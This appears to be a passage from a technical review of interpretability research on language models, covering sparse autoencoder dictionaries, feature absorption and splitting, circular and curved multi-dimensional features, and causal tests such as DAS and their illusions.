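These results are compatible with a canonical set. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so if the model uses superposition, the smallest of these dictionaries must be incomplete, and even 98,304 latents may be too few. It would be stronger evidence against a canonical set if the error levelled off well above zero as the dictionary grew, because missing latents could not explain that. The error was still falling at the largest size, but each doubling reduced it by less.

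Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) studied this unexplained error, which they call the dark matter of SAEs. They found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector. Missing features would leave linearly predictable error, since a linear function can recover a feature that has its own direction. Engels et al. suggest that the SAE itself may introduce some of the remaining error, which adding latents might not fix.

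### Latents that come apart

The oldest evidence against atomicity is feature splitting, in which one latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Leask and colleagues also found the reverse, with some latents in the larger SAE resembling several in the smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To look for such combinations, they trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

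The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Leask and colleagues tested whether such decompositions made sense by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

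The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts are clearly related to the latents but don't fully account for them. "Einstein" could be a feature in its own right, which the model stores close to "scientist" and "German" because the concepts are related. A meta-SAE would then find much the same parts as it would if the "Einstein" latent were merely a combination of them.

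### Broad latents with gaps

Splitting can also leave gaps in the broader latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes this problem, which Chanin and co-authors (2024) call feature absorption. In the poodle example, the sparsity penalty favours a "dog" latent that stays off for poodles. Such a latent looks like a general detector but misses some of the texts it should cover.

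Peng and colleagues found an example among latents for words that begin with "a". These are the shares of each prefix on which the latents fired:

| Latent | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General "a" latent, SAE with 512 latents | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| General "a" latent, SAE with 2,048 latents | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| Latent for that prefix alone, SAE with 2,048 latents | none listed | 87% | 89% | 78% |

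In the largest SAEs, a latent that covered the whole letter reappeared, as the researchers' theory predicts. The gaps in the smaller SAEs also disappeared when the researchers allowed more latents to be active at once, so the sparsity setting was the main cause in this case.

They also prove that large enough SAEs recover both the broad feature and the narrow ones, but only in the sense that some latent fires on the right texts. The directions can still vary. If "poodle" is only ever active together with "dog", then

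$$z_{\text{dog}}\,a_{\text{dog}} + z_{\text{poodle}}\,a_{\text{poodle}} = (z_{\text{dog}} + \lambda z_{\text{poodle}})\,a_{\text{dog}} + z_{\text{poodle}}\,(a_{\text{poodle}} - \lambda a_{\text{dog}}) .$$

With the earlier vectors, $(1, 0)$ for "dog" and $(0, 1)$ for "poodle", setting $\lambda = 0.5$ changes the vector for "poodle" to $(-0.5, 1)$ and raises the strength of "dog" on a poodle text from 1 to 1.5. The activation on that text is still $(1, 1)$, and both latents fire on the same texts as before.

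A negative $\lambda$ produces absorption. With $\lambda = -1$, the strength of "dog" falls to zero whenever the two features are equally strong. Peng and colleagues assume that a narrow feature can be much stronger than the broad one. This excludes the case, because the strength of "dog" would sometimes have to be negative, which their dictionaries don't allow. Even if they are right, related features with definite meanings could still lack definite directions.

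Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption during training. They order the latents and train several groups at once, each containing the previous one, with even the smallest group reconstructing the activation by itself. Suppose the smallest group contains "dog" but not "poodle". On the poodle text, that group's squared error is 1 with "dog" on and 2 with "dog" off, so training favors keeping "dog" on. This builds in the assumption that a broad feature should stay active alongside its narrower versions.

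Tian and colleagues measured how often latents fail to activate on texts similar to those that activate them. For each latent, they collected 15 texts that activated it, asked a language model to write ten similar ones, and calculated the fraction of the new texts that activated the latent, which they call its sensitivity. In a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million latents, they tested 1,347 highly interpretable latents, and 82 of them had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Poorly generated texts don't seem to explain the failures, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

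Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. It was higher in SAEs with more active latents. Absorption would produce both patterns, but other causes might too. Matryoshka SAEs also became less sensitive as they grew, so they haven't solved the problem. The true averages could be lower, because the researchers had to leave out rare latents and those that need a long context, which together made up 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs.

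### Several latents for one job

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out that averages like these weight all latents equally, although a few account for much of an SAE's activity. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs and ranked the latents in each by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activity. A language model then used a description of each latent to rank three texts by how strongly they should activate it. It got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for random guessing. The difference between the two groups is small, and two of the seven architectures didn't show it clearly.

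Dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates (decoder similarity above 0.7). Zhang and Wang describe a pair in an SAE for Pythia 160M. One latent fired on "the" and the other on possessive words such as "whose". In their sample, the latents fired 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together. Yet adding either direction to activations where neither latent was active raised the logit of the same token by a similar amount, 0.56 and 0.61.

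Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, because the SAE seems to have split one direction between two contexts. The two directions are still 42 degrees apart, so it is hard to call them the same, and the test used a narrow set of prompts. But if sharding is common, the number of latents overstates the number of features. Absorption makes individual latents look narrower than the features they represent.

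They propose a set of "atomic interpretable units" as the goal for SAEs, with latents and concepts matched one to one. They call a unit "atomic" if an explanation doesn't divide it further, and the right set depends on how much detail someone wants. This is a reasonable goal for a tool, but units chosen this way may not be the ones the model uses.

### Is the set missing, or does the tool miss it?

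Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and most of these failures could occur either way. The SAE's loss has many local minima, so two runs can produce different dictionaries even if a single dictionary is best. Small dictionaries omit features because they have too few latents for every feature. The sparsity penalty favors combined and absorbed latents whether or not the model has anything like them.

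The experiment with nine seeds is harder to reconcile with canonical units. If every run drew its latents from one finite list, the share of latents found by only one run should fall to zero as runs are added, but the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. A defender of canonical units can answer that nine runs are too few to show where the curve ends, and that the list may contain an enormous number of rare features. In that case, the rare latents should start to match across seeds once SAEs are large enough and have enough data, whereas arbitrary axes in a shared subspace should keep changing with every seed. Overlap between seeds rises with training time and data, which slightly favours the defender, but it falls as dictionaries grow, which either account could explain.

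The most plausible reading so far is that common features recur across seeds, dictionary sizes and training texts, while much of any one dictionary is an accident of training. For pairs like "dog" and "poodle", there may be a correct answer about which texts each feature covers but not about its exact direction. Only some of a model's features would then have canonical directions. Even a latent that appears in every run might reflect a pattern in the text that the model never uses.

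## Features that need more than one direction

Dictionaries may also disagree because SAEs represent each feature as a single direction. If a model stores a feature in a plane or along a curve, no single direction fully represents it, and two SAEs can divide the same plane differently without either being wrong.

### When a feature cannot be split

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that gives a list of numbers for each input on which it is active. If the list has two numbers, the feature's value on each input is a point in a plane. But two unrelated features can also be combined into such a pair, so the definition needs a test for whether the pair is a single feature.

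To apply the test, rotate and shift the candidate's coordinates in any way you like, then divide them into two parts, $a$ and $b$. The candidate is reducible if some choice gives either of these results:

1. The parts are independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of places are roughly like this.
2. The candidate is a mixture, $p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$. Here $\delta(b)$ means that $b$ is exactly zero, and the two pieces have no points in common. In the simplest case, $a$ and $b$ are never active together, like two breeds of dog.

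A candidate that passes both checks is irreducible. The coloured shapes at $(\pm1, \pm1)$ fail the first check if all four are equally common, because knowing the colour doesn't help predict the shape. Points spread evenly around a circle pass it because, however we rotate the axes, one coordinate must be zero when the other is at its maximum. They also pass the second check, because a straight line meets a circle in at most two points, so no coordinate is zero for a sizeable share of the points.

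Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues use two scores instead of a strict test. The first is the smallest mutual information (a measure of dependence) between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that lie near any one line, where "near" means within 10% of the points' typical distance from that line. Two equally common features that are never active together score at least 50% on the second score, and an even circle scores about 22%. Seven points at the corners of a regular heptagon score 29%, so this score barely distinguishes a continuous circle from seven separate states.

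### The weekday circle

The sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from covering a plane with two latents that are usually both active, so the SAE tends to learn many latents with similar directions instead. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting shapes. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th, and the months 28th. Each set of points lay around a circle in calendar order. The radius varied with the feature's intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

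A circle would be convenient for calendar arithmetic. If day $\alpha$ is at an angle of $360\alpha/7$ degrees, adding two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees, and the step from Sunday to Monday needs no special rule. Engels and colleagues tested models on 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 correctly, so the circle alone isn't enough to do the task.

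To find out whether Mistral and Llama use the circle, they fitted a linear map from the activations to the points $(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7), \sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$. They then moved the activation to a different day's point and set everything outside this plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. For points off the circle, the answer depended mostly on the angle.

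At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the point in the plane they had found with the SAE also put the new answer's logit above the old one's, by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted to the task. When they applied the same two planes to layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. This suggests that the SAE's plane captures something more general than the fitted one does.

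These interventions show that the plane encodes the day, but not that the model adds days by rotation within the plane. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a different method in Llama 3.1 8B. For "six months after August", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a prompt about months, the model output "February". When they copied from a month prompt into an arithmetic prompt, the model output the unreduced sum. Two month prompts with the answer "September" could therefore give 9 and 21, a difference that rotation around a twelve-month circle would have erased.

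The model still uses circles to add, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 5, for example, 14 is four-fifths of the way around. Just 28 neurons in one layer perform much of this computation, and removing them cuts accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. So the weekday circle seems to hold the input and the answer in this model, while a more general mechanism does the arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and Mistral may solve the task differently.

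### Seven days or a continuous week

A circle through the seven points for the days of the week also includes the positions between them. Chris Olah of Anthropic suggested that if a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be evidence of a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had found something similar in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" shifted the activation toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it toward Tuesday.

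Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts in *Spokes, not a Ring* but doubt that they represent time. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the weekday plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

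When Gupta and colleagues steered around the ring at layer 2, the model's output also changed unevenly. It hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), by Wurgaft and co-authors, had reported smooth changes, but they steered close to the output, where little computation is left to turn a gradual change into a step. Prompts that were ambiguous between two days moved the activation toward the centre of the ring, along the line for one of the two days, rather than into the gap between them.

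This looks more like superposition than a continuous representation of the week. Seven features that are never active together share two dimensions, much like the pentagon in the toy model, and a shorter vector means less certainty about the day. The calendar order is compatible with this reading because statistics of text can produce it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. The principal components of such a pattern are waves, and the slowest pair, a sine and a cosine, arranges the months in a circle. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) also obtained cyclical arrangements in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* by training networks to store correlated words in superposition.

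The days of the week are a difficult test case for continuous features because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave colour and other continuous quantities for later work.

### Counting characters along a curve

A better candidate comes from text with a fixed line width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a line will end. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to add up the token lengths since the last line break, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits.

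The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still explains 98.5% of the variance in the count, so the probe's good fit doesn't show that the count has a single direction.

Ten latents cover this curve in overlapping ranges. They come from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but covers several layers. One latent is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. At most counts two latents are active, and their relative strengths show where the activation lies between them. Together the ten latents closely reconstruct the averages for all 150 counts, apart from slight kinks.

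The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. Removing the six dimensions substantially raised its loss only where the next token was a line break. Within those dimensions, replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another changed whether the model started a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Putting the counts on a single line would make the vectors for the highest counts very long or neighbouring counts hard to distinguish. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps the vectors at a similar length and still separates the counts. It creates some interference, because the curve has to fold back toward itself, which can make the vectors for distant counts similar again.

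A curve also makes it easier to detect the end of a line. An attention head multiplies the vectors at two positions by its own matrices and takes the dot product of the results. Suppose, as a simplification, that the count $i$ is at angle $\omega i$ on a circle and the line width $k$ at angle $\omega k$. If the head rotates the count by $\omega\varepsilon$, the dot product becomes

$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big),$$

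which is largest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width (as long as the angles stay within one turn). If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only compute something like $ik$, which has no peak near the end of the line.

In Claude, the vectors for character counts and line widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream. After one head's matrices transform them, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The head then attends to the previous line break, which indicates that the line is about to end. This head alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but its output combined with that of heads using different offsets can. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary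 can separate words that fit from words that don't.

The curve's exact shape is less clear. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a model's activations with a fixed, idealised helix. The match was much worse over the full range of counts from 20 to 300, where the helix explained only 18% of the variance. Removing the helix's dimensions had little effect on line breaking except in longer lines.

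### Why distance along a curve can reflect meaning

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) treats a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. Years lie on a line, hues lie around a circle, and a feature that is only present or absent has a single value. The paper first assumes that each value $z$ has its own unit vector $\phi(z)$ and that the map between values and vectors is continuous in both directions. The vectors then have the same overall shape as the values, so a circle of hues becomes a loop and seven separate days become seven separate points.

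They also assume that for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on distance, as $g(d^2)$ for some smooth function $g$ that falls as $d$ grows from zero. For two unit vectors, this gives

$$\lVert\phi(z)-\phi(z')\rVert^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2 .$$

A short step along the curve is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the matching step in meaning. This factor is the same everywhere, so when the steps are added up, the length of any path along the curve is proportional to the distance in meaning.

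If the unit vectors for neighbouring years have a cosine similarity of 0.995, each step between them has length 0.1. Fifty years then cover a length of 5 along the curve, but no two unit vectors can be more than 2 apart. The curve must therefore bend, so straight-line distance and cosine similarity can be poor measures of how far apart distant years are along it, as they can be for distant character counts.

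Modell and colleagues estimated where years of the twentieth century fall along the curve in GPT-2, and the estimated order had a rank correlation above 0.99 with the true order. The theorem doesn't explain why training would make similarity depend on distance. One reason could be the language statistics that Karkada and colleagues describe, which also depend only on the interval between words. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend that account to other shapes, including a sphere for objects in the night sky.

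### More latents, more pieces

An SAE can keep reducing its loss by dividing such a curve more finely. If a point on a circle of radius 1 lies halfway between two latents an angle $\theta$ apart, rebuilding it exactly requires both latents, with a total strength of $1/\cos(\theta/2)$. This total is 1.414 with 4 evenly spaced latents, 1.082 with 8 and 1.009 with 24. The sparsity penalty therefore keeps falling as latents are added, even though the circle is still one feature.

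Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask how this affects the rest of the dictionary. They assume that an SAE divides its $N$ latents among features so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is active and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it with $n_i$ latents. A feature that is simply on or off needs one latent, and a second adds nothing, so a larger SAE moves on to rarer features. A curve can absorb many latents, and if it is common, a small improvement on it may lower the total loss more than a first latent for a rare feature would.

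If frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss on every feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, then the number of features that receive any latents grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, ten times as many latents cover only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, most of the latents went to a single common curve, and an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

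Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on toy shapes whose points varied in distance from the centre, the loss soon levelled off and the SAEs stopped dividing the shape. The weekday circle also varies in radius, so SAEs may stop dividing it too. Gurnee and colleagues found the character-count latents in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split by line width. Finer tiling may therefore explain why some latents fail to match between dictionaries, but nobody has shown how many it accounts for.

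### Refuting linearity or extending it

Engels and colleagues presented their circles as evidence against the claim that models represent everything along one-dimensional lines. Olah conceded in reply that *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He considers the second much more important. A circle can satisfy it, as long as the circle stays readable when other features are added and a more intense version is a longer vector in the same direction.

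On this view, each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin with a fixed meaning, such as "Tuesday" at various strengths. Someone who probes for Tuesday or steers toward it can still use a single direction. The circle is then a continuous family of one-dimensional features, none of which is privileged. Engels and colleagues accept this distinction in a later version of their paper and call their features linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, so much of the dispute was about what "linear" means.

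If features can have any number of dimensions, an entire activation could count as one feature. In the comments on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the post's author warns that a vaguer definition of "feature" could protect the hypothesis from counterexamples. Engels and colleagues limit this risk by requiring features to be sparse, low-dimensional and irreducible, so the extended hypothesis still rules out some possible representations.

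The claim that each feature is a single direction rules out a code in which a vector's length changes what the vector means. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), by Róbert Csordás and co-authors, reports such a code in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time into a single vector. The networks had to memorise and repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest ones stored tokens from different positions at different magnitudes, in layers like those of an onion.

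To see why this isn't linear, let token A be $(1, 0)$ and token B be $(0, 1)$, and add the second token of each sequence at a tenth of its size. This simplified version gives:

| Sequence | Activation |
|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) |
| AB | (1, 0.1) |
| BA | (0.1, 1) |
| BB | (0, 1.1) |

The first token is easy to read by checking whether the first number is above 0.5. But all four points lie on one straight line, and the second token alternates between A and B along it, so no linear probe can separate the A points from the B points. A network has to identify the first token and subtract its contribution before it can read the second.

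This is a counterexample to the claim that neural networks always use linear representations. It is weak evidence about language models, because the networks were tiny and the larger ones among them (128 or more dimensions) stored each position in its own linear subspace. A transformer also keeps a separate vector for every token, so it has less need to compress a sequence into a single vector.

### What replaces a basis

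If some features need a plane, the model may have a definite set of subspaces without a definite set of directions. Engels and colleagues write an activation as $\sum_i V_i f_i$, where the columns of $V_i$ are axes for feature $i$'s subspace and $f_i$ gives its coordinates there. For any rotation $R$,

$$V_i f_i = (V_i R)(R^T f_i),$$

so turning the axes within the subspace changes nothing. Researchers who compare SAEs should therefore compare the subspaces that groups of latents span, which can recur across seeds even when the latents don't, as Gerasimov and co-authors found.

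A subspace can also be too coarse a unit. Six dimensions contain the character-count curve, but most points in them don't correspond to any count, so a full description has to include the curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways an SAE can capture such a shape. A small group of latents can span the whole subspace and act as coordinates, which may mean little individually. Or many latents can each cover a short stretch of the curve. The second kind is easier to interpret, but if the data is spread evenly around a circle, shifting all the latents by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary. A curve with ends, such as the character-count curve, constrains their placement more, and Gurnee and colleagues call their tiling of it canonical. Even so, the model's heads transform the curve as a whole, so the boundaries between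 tiles needn't play a role in its computation.

It is unclear how many features are like this. Engels and colleagues found few multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their method missed others. Their test also measures only how activations are distributed, which is not enough to tell whether even the ring of weekdays is one two-dimensional feature or seven one-dimensional features. That depends on whether later layers respond to the angle or only to the nearest day.

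## Whether causal role can pick out the right units

Asking what later layers respond to, as with the ring of weekdays, means using a causal standard. By this standard, a model's true units are whatever its computation reads and writes, even if another dictionary reconstructs the activations with less error or fewer active latents.

To apply this standard, researchers have to find out what the computation uses. They usually change an activation and watch the output, but a change can have the expected effect for the wrong reason.

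### Swapping along a direction

To test whether a direction $v$ carries some property, researchers take two prompts, A and B, that differ only in that property, and swap B's component along $v$ for A's:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v .$$

The swap succeeds if the model then answers as though B had A's value of the property. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Geiger and co-authors, uses gradient descent to find a $v$ for which such swaps succeed.

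A swap can only succeed if the component along $v$ differs between the prompts and if changing it can affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated places. Their example is a network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden neurons hold $(x, 0, x)$ and its output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$. Neuron 1 varies with the input, but the output ignores it. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only neuron 3 carries the signal. If the input is 1 and the swapped values come from an input of 5, the results are:

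| What we swap | Hidden neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (0.707, 0.707, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The swap in the last row works perfectly even though it leaves neuron 3 unchanged. It uses the variation in neuron 1 to set neuron 2 to a value it never has in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the swap creates a pathway instead of finding the one the network uses.

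Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 Small. After "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". According to earlier work, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups and contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal in that MLP's neurons and in the residual stream just after it. In each place, they swapped the part of the activations that DAS picked out between prompts with the names in opposite orders, then measured the percentage drop in the correct name's logit lead. A drop of more than 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

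| What they swapped | Fall in the lead | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that $W_2$ discards | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

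The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so its output matrix $W_2$ discards at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on variation in those discarded dimensions, whereas the effect of the direction in the residual stream barely depended on the component that does not influence the later heads.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. $W_2$ can write any direction into the stream, and the dimensions it discards usually still distinguish the prompts, so DAS can combine a discarded dimension with one that affects the stream. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

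### Illusion or discovery

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They apply the removal test to neuron 3 of the copying network, a direction both sides accept as correct. That direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, is the sum of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which has no effect on the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which does. Swapping only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects a correct direction.

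The vector remaining after that calculation has length 0.447. If we rescale it to length one, as in an ordinary swap along a direction, the output is 5 again. But the same happens with the illusory direction, because this network has only one output and the part of the vector that affects it always points along $(0, 2, 1)$. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the good direction from the illusory one here. It is more informative in GPT-2, where $W_2$ has 768 outputs.

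Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, and that a real representation has no reason to avoid those directions. Makelov and colleagues similarly concede that the labels in their example network are artificial, because after a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, the illusory direction has the same role as neuron 3. A similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. They think this would make for worse explanations, because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs.

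In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. A logit measure can exaggerate such effects, because lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves its lead. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction on each pair of facts, so DAS may have learned only to return the other fact's answer.

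These criticisms weaken the claim that the effect is large in practice, but they don't explain the result with random weights, which is the best reason to be suspicious of DAS. If DAS finds a direction whatever the MLP's weights are, its success reveals little about what the MLP learned.

### When a part does more than the whole

In GPT-2, swapping one direction in the MLP had a large effect although swapping the entire activation had almost none. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta = h_A - h_B$ be the difference between the activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, which shows how the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. To a first approximation, a swap along the direction $d$ changes the output by

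$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of swapping the whole activation. One direction's effect can therefore exceed this total only if the effects of the other directions sum to a negative number. The direction that bisects the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$ has the largest effect, $\tfrac12(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert)$.

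With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the whole swap has an effect of 1 and swapping only along the halfway direction has an effect of 1.207. The illusion takes its simplest form when $w = (0, 1)$. The output then doesn't depend on anything that differs between the prompts, so the whole swap has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5.

DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to find these halfway directions. In a task where Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review, a DAS direction in the final activation moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole activation did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole swap instead. Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than swapping the whole stream (140.7%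 versus 123.6%), so part of its measured effect may come from the training objective.

Swapping the whole activation is therefore a useful control, because it involves no training. It is equally useful for directions found without DAS, such as J-lens vectors, which researchers choose by how much they raise one word's score. A direction with a larger effect than the control isn't necessarily wrong, but the larger effect is no reason to think it isolates the property better.

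### Imitating a layer

Instead of testing one direction at a time, researchers can learn a whole dictionary from what a layer does. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - W_{\mathrm{dec}} f(h) - b_{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(h)| .$$

An SAE has to reconstruct patterns in $h$ that the MLP ignores, but encoding them does not reduce a transcoder's loss. Cross-layer transcoders also let each latent help predict the outputs of several later MLPs.

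A transcoder's sparsity penalty still favors latents that represent combinations, however. If an MLP writes one vector for "blue" and another for "square", a transcoder can imitate it perfectly with a "blue square" latent that writes their sum. As in an SAE, this incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two separate latents.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection. A transcoder replaces the layer with a function of a different form, so its latents don't correspond to particular weights of the model. The latents are therefore hard to use for editing the weights or predicting what the model will do on different kinds of text.

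### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. Braun and co-authors proposed the first of three related versions, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, in 2025. Bushnaq and co-authors followed the same year with Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, which needs less compute. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, these methods recover the known mechanisms of toy models, including mechanisms that spread over several neurons or layers, work on features in superposition, or need more than one dimension. Researchers have also used the approach on a small transformer to find induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

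The 2026 version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T + \Delta .$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads the activation along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, and there can be more pieces than rows or columns. $\Delta$ is whatever the pieces leave out. A small network then predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every piece at every token. A piece with importance 0 should be removable without changing the model's output, and a piece with importance 1 has to stay. To check this, VPD multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and compares the model's predictions before and after. The full training objective is

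$$L = \beta_1 L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 L_{\Delta} .$$

The first two terms measure how much the predictions change when VPD chooses the $m_c$ to change them as much as possible and when it picks the $m_c$ at random. $L_{\text{importance}}$ keeps the importances low, so that few pieces are necessary on any one token, and $L_{\text{frequency}}$ discourages pieces that are important on many tokens. $L_\Delta$ keeps the leftover small.

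The model's output has to stay roughly the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is removed, not only when all of them are. Suppose two pieces cancel each other. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important and raise the loss. This discourages explanations in which a layer with no net effect contains two large, opposite effects.

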